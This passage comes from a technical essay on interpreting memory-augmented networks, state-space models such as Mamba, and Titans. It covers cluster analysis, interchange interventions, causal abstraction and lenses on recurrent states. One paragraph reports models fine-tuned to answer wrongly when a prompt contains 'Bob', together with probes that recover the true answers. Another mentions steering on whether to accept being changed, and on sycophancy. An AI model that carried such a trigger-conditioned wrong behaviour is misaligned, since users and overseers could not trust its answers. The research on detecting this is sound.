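Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged, but it can change the score. Suppose the distances $a$ and $b$ are 1 and 4, so the score is 0.75. Adding 10,000 to both squared distances raises the distances to about 100.005 and 100.08, and the score falls below 0.001.

This is less damaging to Wang and colleagues' conclusions than it might seem. Adding a constant doesn't change which points are closest to each other, and t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so a match between labels and clusters is unlikely to be an artefact. The proof also allows 500 points to occupy 499 dimensions, whereas the memory cells had 20 or 100. The plots don't establish how strong the grouping is. A simple way to measure this would be to compute the silhouette score on the original vectors with the real labels and then with shuffled ones.

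Better statistics would not distinguish two programs that give the same labels. At step 3, the 6 in the stored pair is both the product so far and the latest numeral, so the clusters fit a program that stores either. The programs would store different values at step 5, where the product is 8 and the latest numeral is 3, but the published plots for this task cover only steps 2 and 3.

The 500 expressions all follow the same pattern, which causes a similar ambiguity. Steps 1 and 7 always contain a + or a −, so a network that empties its stack at these symbols would produce the same averages as one that empties it at steps 1 and 7 whatever the symbol. A fixed schedule is implausible for a network that handles up to 20 low-priority operators, but the analysis doesn't show that the network also follows the inferred program on, say, a product of six numbers.

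The clusters also don't show that the network uses what it stores. For example, the inferred program pushes the running total after every numeral, but no later step of the calculation reads it back. The program either pops the total at the next + or −, or covers it with a pair and then discards both. Only the last total might matter, because the top of the stack also feeds directly into the output. The clusters at step 2 therefore show that the stack holds a value that, according to the program, the rest of the calculation doesn't use.

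The clusters also don't show that the stack holds information the controller lacks. Each pushed vector is a linear function of the controller's state at that moment, so if the pair (6, ×) can be read from the vector, the controller's state contained it too. In all the published examples with clear clusters, for both tasks and both memories, the researchers examined a cell just after the network wrote to it. Plotting the first input's cell several steps later would at least show that the memory retains its contents, though not that the network uses them.

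### Swapping one stored value

Wang and colleagues didn't test whether changing a stored value changes the answer. The following is a proposed experiment that would test this, not a published result.

1. Run the network on 8 + 7 × 3 / 2 − 4 up to the × sign and save the top cell of the stack, which should contain (7, ×).
2. Run it on 8 + 6 × 3 / 2 − 4 up to the same point and replace the top cell, (6, ×), with the saved one.
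3. Let the network read the remaining symbols, 3 / 2 − 4, and record its answer.

If the stack supplies the value, the network will compute 7 × 3 = 21 and keep the 1. Dividing 1 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the total becomes 8 + 1 = 9 and the answer is 9 − 4 = 5. If the controller instead uses its own copy of the 6, the answer will still be 4.

The second outcome is a real possibility. In the inferred program, the controller still has the 6 as its current term right after the push, and replaces it at the next step with what it reads from the stack. A different program could keep the 6 and not use what it reads. If it pushed and popped in the same way, its averages and clusters would be identical to those of the inferred program.

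Exchanging the controller's state (including the LSTM's cells) instead of the stack cell gives the opposite predictions, which makes the test more convincing:

| Source of the stack cell | Source of the controller's state | Answer if the stack supplies the value | Answer if the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with 6 | Run with 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Run with 7 | Run with 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Run with 6 | Run with 7 | 4 | 5 |
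| Run with 7 | Run with 7 | 5 | 5 |

The example has a weakness, however. Because "/ 2" leaves only the remainder after division by 2, any odd replacement gives 5 and any even one gives 4. An answer of 5 would therefore not show that the network had received a 7 rather than a 3. Changing the expression to 8 + 6 × 3 / 9 − 4 solves this without altering the pattern of symbols. The unmodified answer is then 2, and each replacement leads to a different answer:

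| Numeral in the replacement pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if the stack supplies the value | 7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

A network that the swap had merely disrupted would be very unlikely to produce this whole series.

The total beneath the pair provides a negative control. It is 4 in the run with 6 and 5 in the run with 7, and the inferred program never reads it, so replacing only this buried cell should leave the answer unchanged. If the answer did change, the inferred program would be incomplete. It might be missing an effect of the filter that chooses the stack's actions, which also takes the buried cells as input.

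The filter also complicates the main swap, because the new pair could affect which action the network takes as well as which number it multiplies. A researcher could repeat the swap while holding the action probabilities at their original values. If the answer is still 5, the pair's effect came through the readout. The two runs should also match in every other respect, because the pushed vector comes from the whole controller state and might contain the running total along with the pair. These runs match because both start with 8.

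The same test works for reversal with the tape. After the end marker of a five-vector sequence, one would replace the contents of cell 18 with those from another sequence of the same length. Under the inferred program, only the fourth output should change, and it should equal the other sequence's second vector. Each vector has nine random bits, so the probability of a chance match is 1 in 512. If other outputs changed too, the network might be finding its next cell partly by content, and one could check the read weights to see whether it had read from the wrong cell.

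### Causal abstraction

The proposed test applies causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple program correctly describes what happens inside a more complicated system. A researcher assigns each of the program's variables to a part of the network. The program is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which the exchange is one of the basic operations and is called an interchange intervention.

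Let $b$ be the input to the run being changed and $s$ the input to the run that supplies the replacement. If the part $f$ of the network $N$ corresponds to the variable $V$ of the program $P$, the condition is

$$N_{f \leftarrow f(s)}(b) = P_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$$

In the example, $b$ is the expression with 6, $s$ is the one with 7, $f$ is the top cell after step 3, and $V$ is the stored pair. The right-hand side is 5. The same cell after step 4 counts as a different part of the network because it then has a different role. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of input pairs for which the two sides agree.

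A match on one pair is weak evidence, so researchers test many. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment on BERT, a transformer language model, with 1,000 examples of a logical inference task, which give a million ordered pairs. The researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly, and found that their program's variables matched parts of BERT on a significant number of examples, but not all. Wang and colleagues' 500 expressions would give 250,000 ordered pairs to test for each cell and step, which is feasible for such small networks.

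A network can always give the right output and still fail the exchange test for a proposed program. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes one such network. It may run a different program, or it may run the proposed one with its variables stored outside the tested locations.

A variable may be spread over many units, so swapping units one at a time can fail to transfer it. Distributed alignment search instead learns a rotation of the network's state that should place the variable in a few coordinates. The researcher then swaps these coordinates and rotates the state back.

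Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this method on GRUs, LSTMs and transformers. The networks received between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. In one LSTM with a 20-number state, two units followed the count closely, but exchanging both transferred the count in only 39.9% of trials. Someone who had only plotted these units would probably have taken them for the network's counter. In another LSTM of the same size, exchanging a single learned direction, found with a more flexible version of the method, transferred the count in 82.6% of trials.

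### Which mappings should count?

A successful exchange is weaker evidence about the network when the researcher has more freedom in choosing the mapping. Grant and colleagues compared two programs. One counts up while the symbols arrive and down while the network responds. The other keeps separate counts of symbols and responses and stops when they are equal. In a version of the task that used the same token for symbols and responses, neither program matched the GRUs well when the mapping had to be a rotation. When the researchers allowed any invertible linear mapping, both programs exceeded 95%, so the exchange test could no longer distinguish them. This result is less surprising because subtracting one of the second program's counts from the other gives the first program's count.

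The test loses its value if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, such mappings can map any neural network to any algorithm. A sufficiently powerful mapping can do the computation itself, much as an overly powerful probe can learn its task instead of reading out information.

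But restricting the mapping to linear functions can lead to the opposite error. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. They then tried to exchange the symbols at chosen positions between two runs. Linear exchanges always worked in GRUs with 1,024 units but never in GRUs with 48 units, although the smaller networks repeated 95% of the sequences correctly.

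The small networks stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, as if writing one number in the thousands and the next in the tens. An intervention designed for this code worked 83% of the time, so the first result showed only that the researchers had looked for the wrong kind of code. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports a similar dispute in neuroscience, where some researchers find linear mappings too permissive and others find them too restrictive.

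An external memory avoids part of this problem because its design already divides the stored information into cells. Researchers can swap a whole cell without a learned mapping, so they can't accidentally build the program into such a mapping. The result also doesn't depend on whether the cell encodes information linearly.

A whole-cell swap can't show by itself which property of the contents mattered. If the cell with (6, ×) also contained the total of 8, the swap would replace both. To narrow this down, one can choose a second run that differs only in the 6 or use a learned mapping within the cell. Whole-cell swaps are less useful in a stack that mixes items across levels, since one item may be spread over several cells.

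### Exchange experiments on recurrent and memory networks

Recent studies have used swaps on several kinds of recurrent computation, but none of those described here swaps an individual cell in a neural stack or an NTM.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies them to looped transformers, which pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. The main criterion is whether the network produces the result that should follow from the new value, rather than just performing worse. If a run is about to apply an operation $r$ and receives the value $e$ from another run, its next state should be $r(e)$. The arithmetic proposal works the same way, with "multiply by 3" as the operation and 7 as the new value.

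Negative controls also have a precedent in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), which studied RNNs that control an agent. In an ordinary episode, the network most often took about 250 steps to settle on a solution. Starting it from a hidden state that it had reached after settling reduced this to about 50. The number stayed at 50 when the researchers kept only the directions in the hidden state that their analysis had singled out and randomised the rest. It returned to about 250 when they randomised only those directions, which shows that the remaining directions were not enough on their own to preserve the speedup.

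*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) combined exchanges with a controlled comparison like that of Wang and colleagues. The architectures it compared shared the same overall network but differed in the component that carries information between positions. The task was to read a list of letters, each followed by a number, and then give the number for one of the letters.

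Researchers corrupted the relevant letter in the list, then restored the network's internal vector at one position from the original run. Restoring it at the number's position brought the probability of the correct answer back to 100% in the attention network, but to only 5.4% in Mamba. Restoring the vector at the final query instead returned Mamba to its original 90.3%. So the two networks linked letters to numbers in different places, although both had performed well.

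Further interventions showed that Mamba's success depended partly on a short convolution, which filters the last few inputs before they reach its recurrent state. Mamba failed the task without it. The comparison was also imperfectly controlled, because Mamba lacked a type of layer that the other networks had. As with Wang and colleagues' stack, a design's performance may not come from the component it is named after.

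An exchange can also take place between two separately trained networks. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) reports such exchanges between GRUs trained to count and GRUs trained on arithmetic with running totals. These worked less well than the other exchanges, which is consistent with the two tasks leading networks to encode numbers differently. The same approach could test whether the stack and tape networks, which share a controller design, also encode stored vectors similarly.

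*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to swapping the contents of an external memory. Its language-model agents save notes to text files and consult them after the system has replaced their working context. At the first replacement, researchers split each run into three copies that differed only in their notes. One copy kept its own notes, another received blank files, and the third received notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. On average, blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and the wrong notes by 11.5.

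This shows that the agents used the content of their notes, because having a file of normal length was not enough. To show which part of a note affected which decision, the researchers would also have to change a single fact in a note, such as a file name or a price, and predict the resulting action, just as the arithmetic test replaces a 6 with a 7 and predicts a 5.

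## Do state-space models and memories updated during use raise the same difficulty?

State-space models such as Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, have brought recurrence back into language modelling. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, for example, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. Most current interpretability methods come from research on transformers and examine the vector that passes from layer to layer. A Mamba model stores what it has read in a separate recurrent state, so these methods can miss it, just as studying only a controller can miss the contents of an external memory. In other respects, Mamba's state is easier to analyse than an NTM's memory. Titans, which stores information in the weights of a small network, seems harder to analyse than either.

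### A recurrent state in every layer

Mamba processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each token, a vector called the residual stream passes through all the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The residual stream starts afresh at the next token, so it carries nothing forward. Each layer has its own recurrent state for that purpose. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update, here in slightly simpler notation, as

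$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how the input enters the state, and $C_t$ how the layer reads the state. All three depend on the current input. Before the input reaches the state, a short convolution mixes it with the inputs from the last few tokens.

Like an NTM, a Mamba layer therefore works out anew at each step how to write and read. But its state doesn't have a separate cell for each item. Suppose a state of two numbers stores the value 3 under the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5 under the key (0.8, −0.6), with no forgetting. The state is

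$$3 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 5 \times (0.8,\ -0.6) = (5.8,\ -0.6)$$

To read a value, the layer multiplies each entry of the state by the matching entry of the key and adds the results. The first key gives 5.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 3, and the second gives 5.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 5. Both values are recovered exactly, although neither number in the state resembles them. Changing the 3 to a 7 means adding 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the state, which gives (8.2, 2.6). A researcher therefore has to know the key to edit a value, whereas in an NTM with sharply focused writes, replacing one cell would be enough.

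Mamba also differs from an NTM in that a layer's readout cannot influence that layer's later writes, because the readout passes only to the layers after it, and the layer's input at the next token comes from the layers before it. The one exception is when the model generates text, since its output then becomes its input.

A Mamba model's configuration consists of the states of all its layers and the last few inputs to each convolution. It has a fixed size, and a researcher can record all of it, as with an ordinary RNN. In hybrid models such as Nemotron, the configuration also includes the keys and values that the attention layers keep for earlier tokens.

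### Do methods built for transformers work?

The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have developed and tested the methods it covers mainly on transformers, though the methods' aims hardly depend on the architecture. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) was an early test of how well such methods transfer. It studied the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV and mostly found results similar to those for transformers.

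One method was steering. The researchers took pairs of prompts that chose opposite answers to the same question, such as whether to accept being changed, and averaged the differences between their residual stream activations. They then added this average to the residual stream as the model ran. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, and by at most 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Some behaviours, including sycophancy, changed little or not at all in either model.

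The tuned lens, which uses a linear map trained for each layer to predict the next token from the residual stream, also transferred to both recurrent models. Its predictions improved steadily with depth and were better at every layer than those of the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly.

Paulo and colleagues also fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to give wrong answers when the prompt contained "Bob" and correct ones when it contained "Alice". They trained linear probes on easy "Alice" questions, then tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions. They measured this with AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Logistic regression averaged 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM. Results varied widely between tasks, and on two of the eleven the probes did about as well as guessing in both models.

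The steering vectors, the lens and the probes all worked on the residual stream. Their success suggests that Mamba builds up its predictions from layer to layer much as a transformer does, but it reveals little about what the recurrent states store. In the only experiment that involved the state directly, Paulo and colleagues computed steering vectors for it in the same way, and these also changed the models' behaviour. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. They suggest that this is because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

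Steering the state also has a practical advantage because the vector can be added just once, whereas steering the residual stream normally requires adding it at every token. In one example, RWKV wrote a story about dogs in French after a vector for "use French" was added to its state just before its response.

### A name swap in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a more detailed test of what Mamba stores. The model had 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The prompts named three friends, then said that two of them gave something to someone, and the model had to continue with the third name. It did so about 96% of the time.

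To find out which layers passed the necessary information between tokens, the researchers first blocked all of them by replacing the inputs to each layer's convolution with those from a prompt that had one name changed. They then unblocked whichever layer improved accuracy most and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. They always unblocked layer 39 first, and only layers 39 and 15 appeared in every resulting set.

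Further replacements showed that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name one token forward before it enters the state. For each name and position, the researchers averaged the input to the state over 50 to 100 examples. In a new prompt, they subtracted the current name's average from this input and added another name's average. The model then ranked the new name above the original in more than 95% of cases.

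This is good evidence that layer 39 carries the names, because the researchers changed a value and got the output they had predicted. But layer 39 also computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the same input, so the edit may have altered how strongly the layer stored a name, or in which direction, as well as which name it stored. An average from any of the first three names worked in the other two positions, but much less well where a name occurred for the second time. The study covers one small model, four sentence templates and names of a single token.

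### Reading the state through the vocabulary

Numbers such as 5.8 and −0.6 cannot be interpreted without knowing the keys. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to analyse completely (*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, 2026). The networks read a list such as "A 6 B 3 C 7" and then, given the letter B, had to answer 3.

They first worked out how a single-layer Mamba without nonlinear parts could recall the number paired with a letter. The convolution combines each letter with the number that follows it. The state then adds up the numbers, each under a key computed from its letter. When a letter appears again, the model retrieves its number by matching the key. A simplified network with a convolution of length two achieved nearly perfect recall, but failed completely without the convolution. Arora and colleagues had already found that Mamba depends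 on its convolution in the same way.

A trained network could implement this procedure with many different sets of weights. For example, if one weight matrix rotates the vectors, the next can rotate them back without changing the outputs. In an NTM that finds items only by content, the order of the cells is arbitrary, but each cell can still be read separately. In Mamba, the directions in which the state stores information are arbitrary too. Koren and colleagues therefore examined products of weight matrices in which these rotations cancel. In a trained linear network, these products matched the predicted structure almost exactly.

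The state of the trained network looked random. To make it readable, the researchers multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the weights that turn a readout into scores for tokens:

$$H = \Pi_{\text{out}}\; h\; \Pi_{\text{query}}$$

The result closely resembled a table of the stored facts, with high values in the cells pairing a letter with its number. In a linear network, multiplying $H$ by a query gives exactly the scores the network would compute from that state. Unlike a trained probe, this projection uses the network's own computation from state to output.

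The work also shows when recall should fail. A state has room for only a limited number of perpendicular keys. With more facts, the keys overlap and each read picks up parts of other values. For $N_f$ facts, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, an embedding size $D$ and a state size $N$ per channel, Koren and colleagues estimate the probability of a correct answer to a single query as

$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

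where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 facts, 1,024 tokens and $N = 16$, this gives about 61% for $D = 32$ and 97% for $D = 64$. A wrong answer may therefore come from interference, even if the network stored the right fact and searched for it correctly.

The formula closely fitted trained linear networks. It also fitted full Mamba networks after the researchers adjusted one constant. They used the best of several training runs at each size, so the results indicate what a network can learn rather than what it usually learns.

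### A lens for the recurrent state

A large Mamba model has dozens of nonlinear layers between a state and the output, so a researcher can't simply multiply weight matrices together. Wang and Reid approximate this path with a Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and others introduced for transformers. The lens measures how a small change in a layer's vector affects the final layer's residual stream at the same and later tokens. Averaging these derivatives over 1,000 text passages gives a matrix for each layer:

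$$J^h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial h}\right], \qquad J^s = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $s$ is the recurrent state, and $Z$ is the sum of the final layer's residual vectors over the tokens in the passage. To read a state, the lens multiplies it by $J^s$ and applies the model's output layer, which ranks the words in the vocabulary. A high rank means that, on average, such a state makes the word more likely in the model's output. The lens needs no training on labelled concepts.

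Wang and Reid tested the lens on questions with a known intermediate step. One prompt asks which country borders the US state where the Space Needle stands. "Seattle" is a likely step towards the answer, Canada, but does not appear in the prompt. The score is based on the intermediate concept's rank in the layer where the lens ranks it highest. It is 1 if the concept always comes first and 0 if it never enters the top 100. The joint version in the table scales the two readings to equal length and adds them. The scrambled version does the same after shuffling the entries of the state.

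| Task in Mamba-2 | State | Residual stream | Joint | Joint, state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Correcting typos | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Several languages | 0.615 | 0.36 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Several reasoning steps | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

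The state lens did better than the residual lens on all six tasks. Part of the joint version's gain may be due to chance, because the scrambled version also beat the residual lens on four tasks. With 63 layers to choose from, even a meaningless vector can occasionally raise the right word's rank. On poetry, the intact state added little beyond this chance gain, but on order of operations, the difference between 0.807 and 0.515 is far too large to attribute to chance.

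In other models, even when Wang and Reid chose the best version of the state lens for each task, it outperformed the other lens on only five of six tasks in Mamba-1 and in one version of Mamba-3, and on only four of six in another version of Mamba-3.

For the Space Needle question, the state lens at layer 28 ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. Someone examining only the residual stream might have concluded that the model had lost the information. The opposite happened with a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald. "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state lens's top 100, although the model answered correctly.

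Wang and Reid also gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words appeared among the state lens's top five in any layer. The average was 7.5 in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2. When they had earlier examined only some of Mamba-1's layers, the figure was 0.3, so a low count can mean that too few layers were examined. In the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer, the count was 2.1. A transformer keeps information about earlier words in its attention layers, which the lens didn't examine, so the lower count doesn't mean that Pythia remembered less.

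### Changing what the lens finds

To test whether the models used these concepts, Wang and Reid tried to replace one concept with another. For each word, the lens gives a direction in the state or residual stream. The first method, coordinate exchange, swaps the amounts of the source and target directions. The second method, sign-guarded steering, changes a vector $x$ to

$$x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

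where $a$ is the source direction and $b$ the target direction. Without the absolute value, the edit would push away from the target whenever $x \cdot a$ was negative.

In the simpler task, the model had to name an example of a category, and the edit succeeded if the target word entered the top five. In the harder task, the model had to use the new concept, so if the edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer was "Isaac".

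| Model | Names the target after exchange | Names the target after steering | Gives the requested two-step answer after exchange | Two-step questions answered correctly before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 6 of 90 | 20 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 7 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 6 of 90 | 27 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% | 15 of 90 | 49 of 90 |
| Pythia (transformer) | 61% | 75% | 5 of 90 | 19 of 90 |

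Sign-guarded steering was much better at making the models name the target, but in the two-step task it often produced the new concept itself, such as "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In the arithmetic test proposed earlier, the equivalent would be swapping a stored 6 for a 7 and getting 7 instead of 5.

The way the lens works is a likely explanation. It finds the directions that raise a word's score in the output, so a strong push in such a direction should make the model say the word, but later layers may need a different signal to look up a fact about the concept. Wang and Reid don't claim to have identified the cause. The models' limited knowledge also partly explains the low success rates, since Mamba-2 had answered only 25 of the 90 original questions correctly.

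The location of the edit also mattered. In Mamba-3, steering only the state gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 cases, while steering both the state and the residual stream gave it in none. So the state can influence a later step of reasoning, but an edit to the residual stream can hide that influence.

These results do not contradict the success of Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, whose model only had to repeat the name it had stored. Their edits also used averages from the same task, whereas the lens uses averages from ordinary text.

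### A memory made of weights

In the memory-augmented networks described so far, the stored contents change during use while the trained weights stay the same. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, remove this distinction. Their memory $M$ is a small neural network whose weights change with every input, even after training has ended. It works alongside an attention module that covers only a limited stretch of recent text. The basic update is

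$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the memory associates a key with its value, and the gradient $\nabla \ell$ shows how to change the weights to reduce this error. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when an input differs greatly from what the memory already contains. The momentum $S_t$ carries part of the last update forward, and another mechanism lets old contents decay.

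For example, suppose a memory has two weights and returns their dot product with the key, the loss is half the squared error, $\theta$ is 1, and there is no momentum or decay. If the memory starts at zero and stores the values 3 and 5 under the two keys from the Mamba example, its weights become (5.8, −0.6), the same numbers as in that example. If the first key then arrives with the value 7, the memory returns 3, so the error is 4. The update adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8) to the weights, and the memory now returns 7 for the first key, whereas a state that only added new values would return 3 + 7 = 10.

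A memory this simple could be analysed much like a Mamba state. But Behrouz and colleagues doubt that a single vector or matrix is enough to store a long history, so they propose deeper networks. In such a network, one write can change many weights in several layers, and each weight can affect the answers to many keys. The network has no cells to follow or read weights to plot. A researcher could plot $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$, but these only show how strongly the memory changes at each token, not where it stores anything.

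The momentum is also part of the configuration. If $\eta$ is 0.5, the next token applies half of the last update again, even if the new gradient is zero. If someone transferred only the memory's weights from one run to another, the receiving run's momentum would remain and alter the transferred weights.

A researcher could still exchange the entire memory between two runs. The runs would read texts that differ in a single name, followed by enough identical text to move the name out of the attention module's reach. The researcher would then exchange $M$ and $S$ and ask each run for the name. If the memory supplied it, each run should now give the other's name. That outcome would show that the memory carried the name, but not which weights stored it. This experiment is a proposal, not a published result.

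### Removing the memory from Titans

The published evidence on what the memory contributes comes from experiments that remove it or use it alone. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) reimplements Titans because Google had not released the code and the original paper left several design choices open. The reimplementation reads text in chunks, usually of 32 to 128 tokens, so the memory has to connect one chunk with the next.

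In a test of filling in missing words, the full Titans model was right 5.51% of the time, compared with 5.23% without the memory and 5.58% for a standard transformer. Attention alone, without the memory or the fixed extra tokens that Titans adds to each input, was right 5.39% of the time, more often than the version that lacked only the memory. Di Nepi and colleagues call the memory decisive here, but they give no error bars, and differences this small could be due to chance.

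The effect was clearer in predicting which film a user would watch next. A ranking score rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with the full model. BERT4Rec, an established model without such a memory, scored 0.45. Much of the benefit may therefore come from offsetting the harm caused by reading the input in chunks.

"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" also tests the memory module without attention, on forecasting the temperature of an electrical transformer. The module's mean squared error was 0.487, compared with 0.493 for iTransformer, a specialised forecasting model, and 0.552 for an LSTM. Removing attention prevents the network from keeping recent inputs in an attention window instead of its memory, an advantage similar to that of using a feedforward controller. The test shows that the memory module can do the task alone, but not what the module stores or how a complete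 Titans model uses it.

In the last experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the network and let only the memory's weights change on new text. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the frozen parts may no longer have matched the changed memory. The result shows that a memory can change without improving the output. But the experiment tested whether a model improves through repeated exposure to many texts, not whether it can remember a name from a few pages earlier.

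A fixed lookup table, the kind of memory in DeepSeek's Engram (January 2026), doesn't change during use. Training determines its contents, and only the choice of entries depends on the text. The table can supply knowledge, but it can't record that the current story is about Isaac. Removing the table tests how much a model relies on that stored knowledge, whereas clearing an NTM's memory tests whether it needs something it has just read. Exchanging the table's contents between two runs would change nothing because they are identical, so a researcher would have to exchange the retrieved entries instead. The entries are easier to label than an NTM's cells because each entry keeps the same contents from one input to the next.

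### Which of the earlier difficulties remain

Some methods that fail on an NTM work again on Mamba. The entries of $A_t$ act like an LSTM's forget gates, each on a fixed part of the state, so statistics about them show how long information can last. It is also possible to calculate exactly how much the input at token $\tau$ contributes to a layer's readout at token $t$:

$$C_t \left(\prod_{u=\tau+1}^{t} A_u\right) B_\tau x_\tau$$

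The calculation covers only one layer, and each write may already contain information from earlier tokens, as with the DNC. Attribution methods still need a rule, like the one in *MambaLRP*, for handling an input's influence on $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$.

Fixed-point analysis becomes easy but not very informative. In the original Mamba, every entry of $A_t$ lies between 0 and 1. If the model reads the same token repeatedly, the first layer's state approaches a single point and its output settles, and then the same happens in each later layer. The model therefore has exactly one fixed point for each repeated token. That point does not depend on the earlier text, so the speed at which the states approach it is more informative than the point itself.

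| Difficulty | NTM, DNC or stack | Mamba | Titans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information can bypass the memory | Yes, through a recurrent controller | Only for a few tokens, through the convolutions | Yes, through attention to recent text |
| Stored items have no fixed place | Often, because items move between cells | Items overlap in one state, in directions that differ between trained models | Items are spread over the memory's weights |
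| A write can be traced to a later readout | Yes, from the recorded weights | Yes, within one layer | Not directly in a deep memory, because each update depends on the earlier ones |
| A single item can be exchanged | Usually, by replacing a cell | Only if its direction is known | No general method, though the whole memory can be exchanged |

Extra copies of an item are also harder to rule out in Mamba than in a memory-augmented network. A memory-augmented network could keep a second copy in its controller, but a Mamba model has a separate state in every layer, and any of them might hold a copy. If exchanging one layer's state has no effect, the other layers may have supplied the information. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found one layer that nearly all the relevant information had to pass through, but only for one task in a small model. Wang and Reid instead edited many layers at once, which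 accounts for copies across those layers but makes it harder to tell which layer the model used.
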